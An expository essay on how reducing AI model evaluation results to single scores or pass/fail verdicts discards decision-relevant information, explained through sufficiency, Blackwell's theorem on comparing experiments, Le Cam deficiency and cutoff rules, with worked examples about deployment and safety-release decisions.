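# Information lost when model evaluations are summarised as pass/fail results or single scores

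## What does an evaluation tell someone deciding on deployment?

An evaluation tests an AI model by giving it a set of questions or tasks, recording what it does and marking the results. Developers run evaluations before they release a model, governments run them to look for dangerous capabilities, and firms read the results when they choose a model to use. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists business decision-makers, procurement specialists and technical integrators among the users of evaluation reports.

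People deciding on deployment usually receive only a short summary of an evaluation's results. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), a project to standardise how evaluators report results, describes the usual form as a flat triple of the model, the name of the benchmark (a published test that many people reuse) and a score. Sometimes the reader gets only the word "pass". Whether this is enough depends on what the reader has to decide and on what happened to the results before they arrived.

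### From a transcript to a verdict

An evaluation consists of items, each a single question or task. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, calls one attempt at an item a trial and the complete record of that attempt a transcript, consisting of outputs, tool calls, intermediate results and the model's written reasoning. The transcript for a multiple-choice question may be one line. For an agent, meaning a model that works through a task in many steps with tools such as a browser or a command line, it can be as long as a novel. In *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*, Britain's AI Security Institute describes testing agents built on nine models on 71 hacking exercises. The tests produced 6,390 transcripts, which works out at ten per model per exercise.

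A grader then marks the transcript or checks the state in which the agent left its environment, and this is the first stage where pass/fail comes in. In Anthropic's example, an agent must repair a login system that accepts empty passwords. One grader runs software tests, another applies a written rubric for code quality, and others scan the code for faults and check the security log for a blocked login. The evaluator can require a pass from every grader, or can weight their marks and require the sum to reach a threshold. Under either rule, often only a single 1 or 0 remains.

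A score of 0 can mean a harmless failure, a dangerous one or a refusal. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, compare a coding agent that fails through a minor syntax error with one that fails by deleting a whole branch of a project's saved work. In the hacking exercises, one agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts and another set off its provider's policy-violation detector in 30%. A pass rate counts a refusal as a failure, although a refusal is no evidence that the model lacked the skill. Anyone considering publishing a model's weights needs to know whether the model refused or was unable to do the task, because outsiders can retrain a published model until it stops refusing.

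The mark for an individual item can also be debatable. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking item because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the item's designers had foreseen. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares two marking pipelines item by item, one of them from HELM, a large public evaluation project. The pipelines agreed closely on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. On other benchmarks they often disagreed about whether a model had got an item right, and on some of these one pipeline regularly gave higher marks. Such disagreements change the individual marks from which the overall score is calculated.

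Agents also behave differently from run to run, so evaluators often try each item several times and must then combine the results into one number. Two common choices are pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. An agent that succeeds in 75% of single trials gets 98% on pass@3 and 42% on pass^3, if the trials are independent. Pass@3 suits someone who can check three drafts and keep a good one, but a customer service desk needs the agent to succeed every time, so pass^3 is more relevant there. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from an international network of government AI evaluators, also warns that the method of combining trials affects what the evaluator is measuring.

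After evaluators mark the answers, they add up the marks. Suppose an evaluation has 300 right-or-wrong items, 100 in each of three domains, and the model tries each item once.

| What the reader receives | Number of possible results |
|---|---|
| Item-level results | 2^300, a number with 91 digits |
| Three domain scores | 101^3 = 1,030,301 |
| One total score | 301 |
| A verdict on the model | 2 |

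In the last row, the evaluator compares the model's total with a cutoff and reports whether the model passed. The information lost in this step is separate from what is lost when individual responses are marked right or wrong. An evaluator can mark every response on a ten-point scale and publish only "passed", or mark every response right or wrong and publish all 300 marks.

Real summaries can leave out even more detail. MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, has about 16,000 questions. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts many benchmarks on one scale, uses a single average for each model's MMLU results because question-by-question results are not public for many benchmarks.

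These counts are less alarming than they look, because they only measure how many results a reader could tell apart, and most of those distinctions are useless. If the items within a domain are interchangeable, nobody needs to know that the model got item 17 wrong and item 18 right. Which distinctions are useful depends on what the reader is going to do.

### Two models that both score 70%

Suppose the three domains are programming, contract law and medication, with 100 questions each. Model A gets 90% in programming, 90% in contract law and 30% in medication. Model B gets 70% in each. Both average 70%, and 4,186 different combinations of domain scores give that average.

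Suppose a software firm wants help with programming and a hospital pharmacy wants answers about medication. Given the domain scores, the firm would choose A and the pharmacy would choose B, though whether a pharmacy should use either model is a separate question. Given only the averages, each could do no better than choose at random. On average, the firm would then get 10 fewer correct answers per 100 than with A, and the pharmacy would get 20 fewer than with B.

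In statistical decision theory, the *state* is the unknown fact on which the right decision depends. Here, it is how often each model would succeed on the questions the deployer will send it. A *decision problem* consists of the available actions and the payoff of each action in each state. The firm and the pharmacy have the same states and the same two actions but different payoffs, so they have different decision problems.

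In this vocabulary, an *experiment* is any procedure that can be described by the probability of each result in each state, so an evaluation is an experiment. Suppose the items in a domain are independent and the model has the same chance of success on each. A model whose true success rate on medication is 30% will then score 50 or more out of 100 less than once in ten thousand tries, while a model whose true rate is 70% will almost always do so. The medication score therefore separates these two states very well. The total lands around 210 whether the true rates are 90/90/30 or 70/70/70, give or take six items in the first case and eight in the second, so it does not separate them well.

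A *summary* is anything the evaluator computes from the results without running the model again. Domain scores summarise the item-level results, the total summarises the domain scores, and the pass/fail verdict summarises the total.

A third deployer runs a general assistant and gets questions from all three domains. If a fraction *s* of them concerns medication, model A answers 90 − 60*s* percent correctly and model B answers 70 percent. A is the better choice when *s* is below one third, and B when it is above. They tie at exactly one third, which is the weight the plain average gave to medication. So a deployer whose questions arrive in the same proportions as the test's, and who values every correct answer equally, loses nothing in this choice by seeing only the average. The second condition is harder to meet. If a wrong dose does far more damage than a wrong line of code, the average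 is misleading even for a deployer whose questions are evenly split across the domains.

Lost detail matters only if it could have changed a decision. Suppose the pharmacy refuses any model that scores below 60% on medication. It would reject a model at either 30% or 45%, so it doesn't need to know which score the model got. But it would reject a model at 55% and might accept one at 65%, so a summary that blurs those two scores can lead it to the wrong choice. A researcher trying to repair the model may want all of these numbers, because they are making a different decision.

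An evaluation report is hard to write because it has many readers, and the writer mostly doesn't know what each stands to gain or lose from a decision. A summary serves all of them if it is what statisticians call sufficient, meaning that the discarded detail would add nothing to what the summary reveals about the state of the world.

### The 2023 argument against reporting only aggregates

The current debate about reporting goes back to *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, a policy article that Ryan Burnell and 15 co-authors published in *Science* in 2023. They argued that aggregate scores make it hard to predict how a system will do in a particular situation, and that the item-level results that would help are rarely available.

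Their leading example has the same structure as the two 70% models, but it harmed real people. A system for classifying faces as male or female was 90% accurate overall, but a breakdown showed that it misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. They also objected that an average hides how much weight each task gets. On the leaderboard for BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 language tasks, a sports-understanding task counted as much as a causal-reasoning task. They wrote that such choices are seldom carefully considered or explained.

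The breast-cancer case in the same article is the most useful one for a deployer. An AI system was better overall at screening than six human radiologists, yet it missed several cancers that all six had caught. A deployer who sees only the overall result may conclude that the system should replace the radiologists, but the missed cancers are a reason to consider using both. The breakdown is worth reporting because it can change the deployment decision.

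Burnell and his co-authors recommended that:

- evaluators break performance down by the features of the problem that affect it or might affect it, and explain how they aggregated;
- benchmark designers target specific capabilities, vary the important features systematically and label each item with them;
- evaluators release every recorded result for every system on every item, including response times and traces where they exist;
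- they also release the information about the items, labels included, so that other people can run their own breakdowns.

The article says that only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their evaluation results. That figure comes from a 2018 analysis by Gundersen and Kjensmo, and the field has changed a great deal since then. But *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) still describes evaluators as routinely discarding item-level evidence once they have their aggregate scores, and proposes a public archive as a remedy. Readers often can't repeat the test either. Reuel and colleagues examined about 102,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one setting needed to run the test again.

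Burnell and his co-authors acknowledged that labelling items takes work and that slicing the data into small pieces can produce findings that are only noise. At a true success rate of 70%, the standard error is 2.6 percentage points on 300 items, 4.6 on 100 and 14.5 on ten. If the 300 items are split into thirty categories of ten, a few categories will look terrible by luck alone. The researchers concluded that the right presentation depends on the context and that evaluators should weigh the drawbacks of a breakdown against the consequences of a failure. That is sensible, but somebody still has to choose which breakdown to make, which they admit takes time and expertise.

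A short summary can still be useful. The policy staff whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed wanted clear takeaways because they have little time to piece together technical results. *Evaluation Cards* therefore presents the same record as a plain-language summary by default and with methodological detail on request. NAAIMES similarly says that averages are useful for headline comparisons but "insufficient on their own", and that evaluators should keep the full logs.

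### Information that the test never collected

A pharmacy that has only the 70% score can ask the evaluator for the medication score. If the evaluation contained no medication items, somebody has to run another test.

This second kind of ignorance comes from the choice of test cases, not from the summary. Burnell and colleagues point out that the face classifier's accuracy would have risen sharply if the testers had used only light-skinned faces, with no change in the system. Even the most detailed breakdown of that test could not have revealed the errors on darker skin. This is why they asked for changes to the benchmarks as well as to the reports.

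Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that software project maintainers would reject half of the solutions that pass SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports. SWE-bench checks whether a repair passes the project's tests, but not whether the code is readable or fits the rest of the project. The evaluation record does include the repair, so anyone who kept it can still show it to a maintainer.

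Item-level results can also show that a score is a poor measure of an ability without providing a better one. One task in bAbI, an older reasoning benchmark, tests simple deduction with puzzles about which animal is afraid of which. The 2026 data-release proposal grouped 1,000 of the task's items by how models performed on them, and the groups matched the correct answers, with sheep in one, wolf in another, and mouse and cat in the third. The scores therefore depended partly on which animal a model was inclined to name. The average hides this pattern, but finding it still doesn't give a clean measure of deduction. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports a similar discovery in TAU-bench, a customer-service benchmark. Logs showed that an agent supplied with the benchmark had examples from the test in its instructions, and the paper drops that agent from its analysis.

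Statistical methods can extend a test's results somewhat beyond its own items. NIST AI 800-3, a separate report, fits statistical models to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks. It uses them to estimate the difficulty of each item and "generalized accuracy", which is roughly the success rate on further questions of the same sort. These estimates help a deployer whose questions resemble those in the test, but not the pharmacy whose test has no medication items.

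## When does a summary lose nothing for any decision?

A summary is *sufficient* if, given the summary, the detail it leaves out has the same probabilities in every state. A reader who has the summary could generate the missing detail at random from those probabilities, and the resulting record would be as good a guide to the model as the real one. Having the real detail therefore wouldn't improve any decision.

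Statisticians check for this with the *factorisation criterion*. Write x for the item-level results, T(x) for the summary and s for the state. T is sufficient exactly when the probability of the results splits into two factors:

P(x | s) = g(T(x), s) × h(x)

The factor g may depend on the state, but it depends on the results only through the summary. The factor h may depend on every detail of the results, but not on the state. So if two sets of results have the same summary, they have the same likelihood ratio between any two states, which means they provide the same evidence about which state is true.

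### When the total is enough

Suppose a model answers n independent items and has the same chance p of getting each one right. Any particular record with t right answers has probability

p^t × (1 − p)^(n − t)

This depends on the record only through t, so g is the whole expression, h is 1, and the total is sufficient. If the model got 210 of 300 items right, every set of 210 items is equally likely to be the ones it got right, whether p is 0.5 or 0.9. QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* applies the same argument to a count of repeated signals. The total is sufficient even if the items are not independent, as long as records with the same total are equally probable in each state.

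Now give the test two domains, with success probability p1 in programming and p2 in medication. A record with t1 right out of n1 and t2 right out of n2 has probability

p1^t1 × (1 − p1)^(n1 − t1) × p2^t2 × (1 − p2)^(n2 − t2)

The pair of domain totals is sufficient, but their sum is not. The smallest example has one item in each domain and a total of 1. If the model succeeds 90% of the time in programming and 30% in medication, it gets only the programming item right with probability 0.63 and only the medication item right with probability 0.03, so a total of 1 comes from the programming item 21 times in 22. If both success rates are 70%, it comes from the programming item half the time. Which item the model got right is therefore evidence about the state, and the total discards it. If the items follow the Rasch model, the total is sufficient even when they differ in difficulty, as explained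 in the discussion of when one score can stand for many capabilities.

A single number can still be sufficient for two domains if there are few enough possible states. If a reader knows that the model scores either 90% on programming and 30% on medication or 70% on both, the likelihood ratio between these two states is sufficient. Compared with a wrong answer, each right programming answer adds 1.35 to the logarithm of this ratio, and each right medication answer subtracts 1.69 because it is evidence against the first state. The ordinary total adds the two counts of right answers, so it isn't sufficient for this reader.

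Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, generalised this to any finite number of states. He replaced each result with a list of probabilities, one for each state, that a reader would hold after seeing the result if they had started out thinking every state equally likely. A reader can achieve anything with this list that they could with the original results. A summary therefore never needs more numbers than there are states, however many items the test has.

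All of this depends on the assumed probabilities being right. The total is sufficient if the items share one success probability, but a reader who has only the total can't check whether they do. If an evaluator thinks the success rate may vary between topics, there are more possible states to consider, and the total is no longer sufficient for that larger set.

### Blackwell's theorem

Sufficiency is a relation between a summary and the results it came from. Readers also have to compare reports from two different tests, and Blackwell used a broader relation for this.

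A finite experiment can be written as a table M with one row for each state and one column for each possible result. Each row holds the probabilities of the results in that state. Another experiment N is a *garbling* of M if somebody who sees only M's result can produce N's result from it, using a random device if necessary. Then N = MK, where each row of K gives the probabilities of N's results after one of M's results. K must be the same in every state, because the person doing the garbling knows nothing about the model beyond M's result. Totals, domain scores and pass/fail verdicts on a model are garblings of the item-level results, with a K made up of zeros and ones.

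Suppose a careless grader marks each response correctly as right or wrong and then flips 10% of these verdicts at random. A model with a true success rate of p scores 0.8p + 0.1 on average, so a 90% model drops to 82% and a 30% model rises to 34%. An evaluator who knows the flip rate can correct the average by subtracting 0.1 and dividing by 0.8, but this doesn't remove the extra noise. For a model with a true rate of 70%, the evaluator needs about 167 of this grader's verdicts to match the precision of 100 correct ones.

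When a grader wrongly passes well-written answers, the errors depend on the response as well as on the correct verdict. The marks are therefore a garbling of the transcripts but not of the correct verdicts, and they may contain information about how well the model writes that the correct verdicts lack.

Blackwell's theorem connects garbling with decisions. For two finite experiments M and N on the same states, these conditions are equivalent:

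- In every decision problem, and whatever the reader's initial beliefs about the states, the best expected payoff with M is at least as high as with N.
- N is a garbling of M.

To see that the second condition implies the first, suppose N = MK and take any rule for acting on N's results. A reader who has M's result can use K to randomly generate a substitute for N's result, then apply the rule to it. In each state, the substitute has the same probabilities as N's real result, so the reader gets the same expected payoff. Using M's result directly may give a higher payoff, so a reader with M can always do at least as well as a reader with N.

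Conversely, if N is not a garbling of M, N is better than M for at least one decision. The tables that a reader can produce by garbling M form a closed convex set that does not contain N. By the separating hyperplane theorem, there are numbers w(s, y), one for each state s and each result y of N, such that the sum of w(s, y) × N(s, y) is higher than the same sum for any table in the set. Consider a decision in which all states are equally likely and each y names an action with payoff w(s, y) in state s. A reader who sees N's result and takes the action with that name gets a higher expected payoff than any reader of M can, because any way of choosing these actions from M's results is itself a garbling of M. QuantEcon sketches another proof based on the reader's beliefs after each result.

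In 1951, Blackwell proved the easy direction in general and the converse for two states, but left open whether the converse held for more than two. Sherman and Stein then proved the converse for finitely many results. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) gave a new proof without this restriction.

The theorem gives a precise reason to prefer item-level results to a total, and a total to a verdict on the model. Each step of summarising is a garbling, so it can't improve any decision and may make some worse. But this assumes the reader can use the extra detail. *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice* (2014) points out that choosing the best action requires knowing or estimating both the probabilities of the states and the table of the experiment. Someone who misreads a detailed report can make worse decisions with it than with a plain verdict.

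### Tests that neither beat nor lose to each other

If one experiment serves every decision problem at least as well as another, it stands above it in the *Blackwell order*. Many pairs have no such ranking. Consider two safety tests:

| | Share of unsafe models that fail | Share of safe models that fail |
|---|---|---|
| Test X | 100% | 30% |
| Test Y | 70% | 0% |

Neither test is a garbling of the other. To reproduce Y's results from X, a reader would have to fail no safe models. But safe models can get either result on X, so the reader could never fail any model, and would miss the 70% of unsafe models that fail Y. To reproduce X's results from Y, a reader would have to fail every unsafe model. Unsafe models can get either result on Y, so the reader would have to fail every model, including all the safe ones.

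Blackwell's theorem implies that each test is better than the other for some decision. Suppose half of 100 candidate models are unsafe, and a developer loses 1 unit for each safe model withheld. If each unsafe model released loses 10 units, a developer who follows X withholds 15 safe models and loses 15 units. A developer who follows Y releases 15 unsafe models and loses 150, and would lose only 50 by ignoring Y and withholding every model. Now suppose "release" only means lending a prototype to a few testers on an isolated machine, and each unsafe model released loses 0.1 units. A developer with X does best to ignore it and release every model, losing 5 units, while a developer who follows Y loses 1.5. X is the better test whenever releasing every model has a higher expected loss than withholding every model, and Y is better when releasing every model has the lower expected loss.

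If the two tests err independently, running both is better than choosing between them. A model that fails both must be unsafe, and a model that passes X must be safe. The other possible result, failing X and passing Y, occurs for 30% of safe models and 30% of unsafe ones, so it is no evidence either way. Three grades therefore keep everything the tests revealed. If the evaluator instead publishes a single pass/fail verdict, the reader learns no more than one test would have shown. Requiring a pass on both tests gives the same verdict as X alone, and requiring only one pass gives the same verdict as Y alone.

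With only two states, safe and unsafe, a graph shows whether one experiment dominates another. For each false-alarm rate (the share of safe models that fail), it plots the highest detection rate (the share of unsafe models that fail) that a reader can reach if random choices are allowed. One experiment dominates another exactly when its curve is nowhere lower. Blackwell described the two-state comparison in terms of false alarms and missed detections, which statisticians call type I and type II errors. The curves are enough because one can build the payoff of any two-state decision problem from two-action choices, and each such choice selects a point on the curve.

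The curves for X and Y cross at a false-alarm rate of 23% and a detection rate of 77%. If a developer can tolerate only 10% false alarms, Y detects 73% of unsafe models. To get X's false alarms that low, the developer would have to let through a random two thirds of the models that fail X, and would then detect only 33% of unsafe models. At 30% false alarms, X detects all unsafe models and Y detects 79%.

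A ranking can cover more pairs if it leaves out decision problems that nobody faces. Economists and statisticians have rankings of this kind, such as one that Erich Lehmann proposed in 1988. But Yang and Yang (2026) prove in *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* that, if readers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, no ranking weaker than Blackwell's can have both a description in terms of payoffs and an equivalent description in terms of how one experiment's information turns into another's. Evaluators can still compare tests for a limited class of decisions, but they have to use the payoffs and can't rely on an equivalent of the garbling test.

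### More information can mean a worse decision

Another way to force a ranking is to measure information in bits. *Entropy* measures how uncertain a reader is about the state, and *mutual information* is the average amount by which the result of an experiment reduces it. By the *data processing inequality*, no processing of the results can increase this amount:

I(state; summary) ≤ I(state; full results)

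If every state has a positive initial probability, the two sides of the inequality are equal exactly when the summary is sufficient. The inequality follows from Blackwell's theorem because mutual information corresponds to the payoff in one decision problem, in which a forecaster earns the logarithm of the probability they gave to the true state. An experiment that is better for every decision is also better for this forecaster.

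A summary that is better for this forecaster isn't necessarily better for other people's decisions. When half the models are unsafe, X and Y both provide 0.49 bits of information, but the two developers above had good reasons to prefer different ones. QuantEcon works through a pair with the same structure and also finds equal mutual information but opposite preferences.

An experiment can even provide much more information and lead to worse decisions. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017), in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order*, give an abstract example that translates easily into debugging. A model has no fault with probability 3/8, fault A with probability 3/8 and fault B with probability 1/4. An engineer can attempt one repair and earns 1 if it matches the fault and nothing otherwise. There are two diagnostic tests, V and W, each of which reports "A" or "B":

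| | No fault | Fault A | Fault B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that V reports "B" | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Chance that W reports "B" | 0 | 2/3 | 1 |

W provides more information about the state than V (0.66 bits against 0.31), but the engineer's expected payoff is lower with W (3/8 against 1/2). Much of W's extra information is about whether the model has a fault at all, which doesn't affect the choice of repair. V is better at separating fault A from fault B, the only distinction that matters for that choice.

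These figures depend on the starting probabilities. If the engineer already knew that the model had a fault, V would provide more bits than W as well. But Rauh and colleagues also cite earlier work in which one experiment provides more mutual information whatever the starting probabilities, and is still worse for some decision. For example, suppose an abstaining test has a 55% chance of revealing whether a model is safe and otherwise gives no answer, while a forced-choice test always gives an answer and is right 89% of the time. If the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, the abstaining test provides 0.55 bits and the forced-choice test 0.50, and the abstaining test also provides more at all other odds. Yet someone who has to guess once whether the model is safe, at even odds, will be right 77.5% of the time with the abstaining test and 89% with the forced-choice test.

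So reporting that a summary "retains 95% of the information" in bits doesn't tell readers how much worse their decisions may get.

### Summaries that lose only a little

Blackwell's order is hard to satisfy, especially with more than two states. Suppose a model is low, medium or high risk, and a test fails 0%, 50% and 100% of models in these groups, the probabilities Blackwell used to illustrate this. Any pass/fail garbling of that test must fail medium-risk models at a rate halfway between the other two. A test that fails 49%, 50% and 52% is nearly useless, but the first test does not dominate it because 50 isn't halfway between 49 and 52.

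For practical purposes, one needs to know how much a decision-maker could lose. Lucien Le Cam, a French mathematician, introduced a measure of this in the 1960s. The *deficiency* of experiment M relative to experiment N is the error in the best possible imitation of N from M:

δ(M, N) = the minimum over K of the maximum over states s of the distance between (MK)(s) and N(s)

The distance here is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of results. If all payoffs lie between 0 and 1, then for every rule that uses N there is a rule that uses M whose expected payoff is at most δ lower in every state. If payoffs span a range of size R, the bound is δ × R. The proof is the same imitation argument, but with an approximate imitation. Some definitions of the distance omit a factor of one half, which doubles δ, so a reported deficiency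 is hard to interpret without its normalisation.

In the three-risk example, results from the good test can be used to simulate those of the nearly useless one with an error, or deficiency, of 0.0025. If the best and worst outcomes are 10 million dollars apart, choosing the good test over the nearly useless one lowers the expected payoff by at most 25,000 dollars. The deficiency is about 0.49 when the nearly useless test is used to simulate the good one.

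The same calculation shows when a total is almost sufficient. In the test with one programming item and one medication item, a reader who sees a total of 1 can toss a coin to decide which item to mark as correct. The resulting error is half the difference between the two success rates, so if the rates never differ by more than 2 percentage points, the deficiency of the total is at most 0.01.

A longer test makes this worse. With 100 items in each domain and success rates near 70% that differ by 2 points, the same kind of imitation has an error of about 0.12. The domain scores are precise enough to provide some evidence of the 2-point difference, which the total doesn't show. This error is a worst-case bound, and most deployers don't care about 2 points. But adding up the scores can discard more from a large evaluation than from a small one, even though the large one's total is more precise.

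Feng, Qian and Tang (2025), in *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, propose a related measure for forecasts of a yes/no outcome. Their *informativeness gap* is the largest payoff advantage one predictor can offer over another in any decision problem where each action's payoff differs by at most 1 between the two outcomes. This condition limits each action separately, whereas Le Cam's bound puts all payoffs between 0 and 1. If both predictors are calibrated, so that events they give an 80% chance happen 80% of the time, the first predictor's gap over the second is zero exactly when the second dominates the first in Blackwell's sense.

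Tests X and Y become calibrated predictors if readers turn each result into a probability that the model is unsafe. If half the models are unsafe, that probability is 77% after failing X and 0% after passing it. For Y, it is 100% after failing and 23% after passing. The gap between X and Y is then 0.16 in each direction. Each test is clearly better for some decision, which a single ranking would hide.

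The measure also covers miscalibrated predictors, on the assumption that readers take each forecast at face value. In Blackwell's framework, by contrast, readers know the experiment's probabilities and would correct for a predictor that gives 90% when it should give 60%. Feng and colleagues tested four language models as forecasters of weather and Bitcoin prices. They looked at cases where two standard measures, the Brier score (the average squared error of the forecasts) and expected calibration error, disagreed or nearly tied, and gave one example from each dataset where the new measure separated the forecasters more clearly. They also tried six methods of recalibrating forecasts. Several reduced the calibration error but made the forecasts less useful by the new measure in a substantial share of tasks. This can happen because some methods, such as sorting forecasts into bins, merge forecasts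 that readers could previously tell apart, which is a form of garbling.

### What repeated runs change

Evaluators usually run a test more than once. Blackwell proved that if M dominates N in a single run, then n independent runs of M dominate n independent runs of N. The reverse isn't always true, because some experiments that can't be ranked on one run can be ranked on many.

An abstaining test might come back blank half the time and otherwise always be right, while a forced-choice test is right 90% of the time. After one run, someone who guesses at even odds when the result is blank is wrong 25% of the time with the abstaining test and 10% with the forced-choice test. After ten runs of the abstaining test, they have to guess only if all ten came back blank, so they are wrong 0.05% of the time. A majority vote over ten forced-choice results, with ties broken at random, is wrong 0.09% of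 the time.

For this pair, the abstaining test is at least as good for every decision whenever it does at least as well on the even-odds guess. This happens at six runs, at eight and at every number from ten upwards, but not at seven or nine. The pattern is uneven because an even-numbered run can tie a majority vote but not reverse it, while every extra run halves the chance that the abstaining test is still blank. An evaluator who can run the tests many times should therefore be more willing to accept inconclusive results in exchange for fewer wrong ones. This holds only if the runs are independent, because a test that comes back blank because it doesn't suit a particular model will keep coming back blank.

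Repeating tests X and Y never makes either one dominate the other. After n runs, a safe model fails X every time with probability 0.3^n, and an unsafe model passes Y every time with the same probability. Both probabilities shrink as n grows, but X can still fail a safe model and Y can still pass an unsafe one.

Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2019), in *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, worked out when repetition produces a ranking for two states. They use *Rényi divergences*, a family of measures of how strongly an experiment's results favour the true state. Writing P1(x) and P0(x) for the probabilities of result x in the two states, the divergence of order t is

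R_t = 1/(t − 1) × log of the sum over x of P1(x) × (P1(x) / P0(x))^(t − 1)

for any positive t other than 1, with a limiting formula at 1. Higher values of t give more weight to rare results that are very strong evidence. Divergences add up over independent runs, so repetition never changes which experiment has the higher one. Mu and colleagues proved that M dominates N for every sufficiently large number of runs exactly when M has the higher divergence at every t, with each of the two states taken in turn as the true one. The result requires that no single result settles the state with certainty, though they show that this can be relaxed for the better experiment. It also excludes pairs whose strongest possible evidence for either state is exactly equal.

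With three states, no equally simple condition is known. Liu (2026), in *Blackwell Boundaries*, gives a counterexample to conditions that Mu and colleagues had conjectured to be enough. It uses two pass/fail tests, G and H:

| | State 0 | State 1 | State 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of failing G | 50% | 20% | 80% |
| Chance of failing H | 50% | 40% | 73.3% |

If the reader can rule out any one of the three states, G dominates H, but the garbling of G that imitates H depends on which two states remain. For states 0 and 1, the reader must report a fail for two thirds of G's fails and one third of its passes. For states 0 and 2, the proportions are eight ninths and one ninth. No single garbling works for all three states, and Liu proves that this remains true after any number of runs.

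That part of the proof is short enough to check by hand, and it relies on the fact that no power of 2 is also a power of 6. The claim that G and H meet all the conjectured conditions is harder to check. It appears in a single-author preprint from September 2026, and Liu checked it with Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. For evaluators, the example means that showing a test is better at separating low from medium risk, medium from high, and low from high does not show that it is better for every decision involving all three levels.

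## When is a pass or fail enough for one decision?

Blackwell's order covers every possible decision. Someone who only has to decide whether to release one model can use a much less detailed summary, which has to distinguish two results only if they should lead to different actions.

### One message for each action

Suppose an evaluator can send a reader many messages, and two of them would both lead the reader to release the model. The evaluator could send the first message in both cases and the reader would still release, because an action that is best after each of two messages is also best for someone who knows only that one of the two applies. Repeating this step shows that a reader never needs more messages than they have actions to choose from. *Algorithms for Persuasion with Limited Communication* (2020) uses this argument to turn any set of messages into a list of recommended actions.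 *A Persuasive Approach to Combating Misinformation* (2023) works through the algebra for a sender who has only a noisy estimate of the state, as evaluators usually do.

Take an invented hazard test that gives each model one of three grades:

| | Low | Mid | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability if the model is safe | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Probability if the model is unsafe | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

In this example, one model in five is unsafe. Releasing a safe model has a value of 1, releasing an unsafe one has a value of −L, and withholding a model has a value of 0. The probability that a model is unsafe is 3% after a low grade, 27% after a mid grade and 60% after a high grade. Releasing is better than withholding when this probability is below 1/(1 + L), which is 50% at L = 1, 20% at L = 4 and about 9% at L = 10.

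At L = 1, the reader should therefore release after low or mid and withhold after high. Low grades contribute 0.8 × 0.7 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.54 to the expected payoff and mid grades contribute 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.10, for a total of 0.64. A verdict on the model that merges low and mid into "pass" gives the same 0.64. At higher values of L it does worse:

| What the reader receives | L = 1 | L = 4 | L = 10 |
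|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Lenient verdict (low and mid pass) | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Strict verdict (only low passes) | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| The grade | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.36 |

A model that passes the lenient test has a 10% probability of being unsafe. At L = 10 that is slightly too risky, so the reader withholds every model, whether it passes or fails. At L = 1, even models that fail the strict test are worth releasing, since a failure may only mean a mid grade, so the reader ignores the strict verdict and releases every model.

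The loss from the lenient verdict rises and then falls as the stakes grow. It is zero until L reaches 2.67, where a reader who could see the grades would stop releasing mid-grade models. It then climbs to 0.38 at L = 9, where a pass stops being enough to justify release. After that it shrinks, and beyond L = 28 it is zero again because even a low grade is too risky. So a verdict can be adequate for someone who hardly minds an unsafe release and for someone who would never release anything, but cause a large loss for someone in between.

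The general rule behind the table is short. Write v(a, x) for the contribution of result x to the expected payoff if the reader takes action a:

v(a, x) = the sum over states s of P(s) × P(x | s) × payoff(a, s)

A reader who sees x picks the action with the highest v(a, x). A reader who sees only a message that merges several results must pick one action for all of them, so they can get at most the highest *sum* of v(a, x) over those results. This equals what the first reader gets only if a single action is best, perhaps tied, for every result in the message. Sufficiency is a stricter requirement. The lenient verdict merges low and mid grades, which have different likelihood ratios (1/7 and 3/2, unsafe to safe), so it is not a sufficient summary of the grades, but it does not reduce the value the reader can get from this decision at L = 1.

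### When the best rule is a cutoff

Two messages are always enough for two actions, but they don't have to mean "below the cutoff" and "above the cutoff". A cutoff is the best way to split the results if two conditions hold:

- As the true hazard rises, the better action changes at most once, from releasing to withholding.
- For any two hazard levels, the likelihood ratio of the higher to the lower rises with the result, so a worse result is always stronger evidence of a more hazardous model. Statisticians call this the *monotone likelihood ratio property*.

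To see why these are enough, let d(s) be the advantage of withholding over releasing at hazard level s, which is negative at low hazard and positive at high hazard. Suppose withholding is at least as good as releasing after some result x, so that the average of d(s), weighted by the joint probability of s and x, is at least zero. Moving to any worse result y multiplies each weight by P(y | s) / P(x | s), which rises with s. The positive terms are therefore multiplied by at least as large a factor as the negative ones, so the new average is also at least zero and withholding is still at least as good after y.

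This argument assumes the reader has initial beliefs about the hazard, but Karlin and Rubin (1956) showed in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio* that such beliefs aren't needed. For any decision rule, some cutoff rule does at least as well in every state, though it may have to choose at random when a result lands exactly on the cutoff. They proved the corresponding result for any finite number of actions, with a higher action for each higher band of results. Their conditions cover the normal, binomial and Poisson distributions, so the results apply to a count of right answers on interchangeable items.

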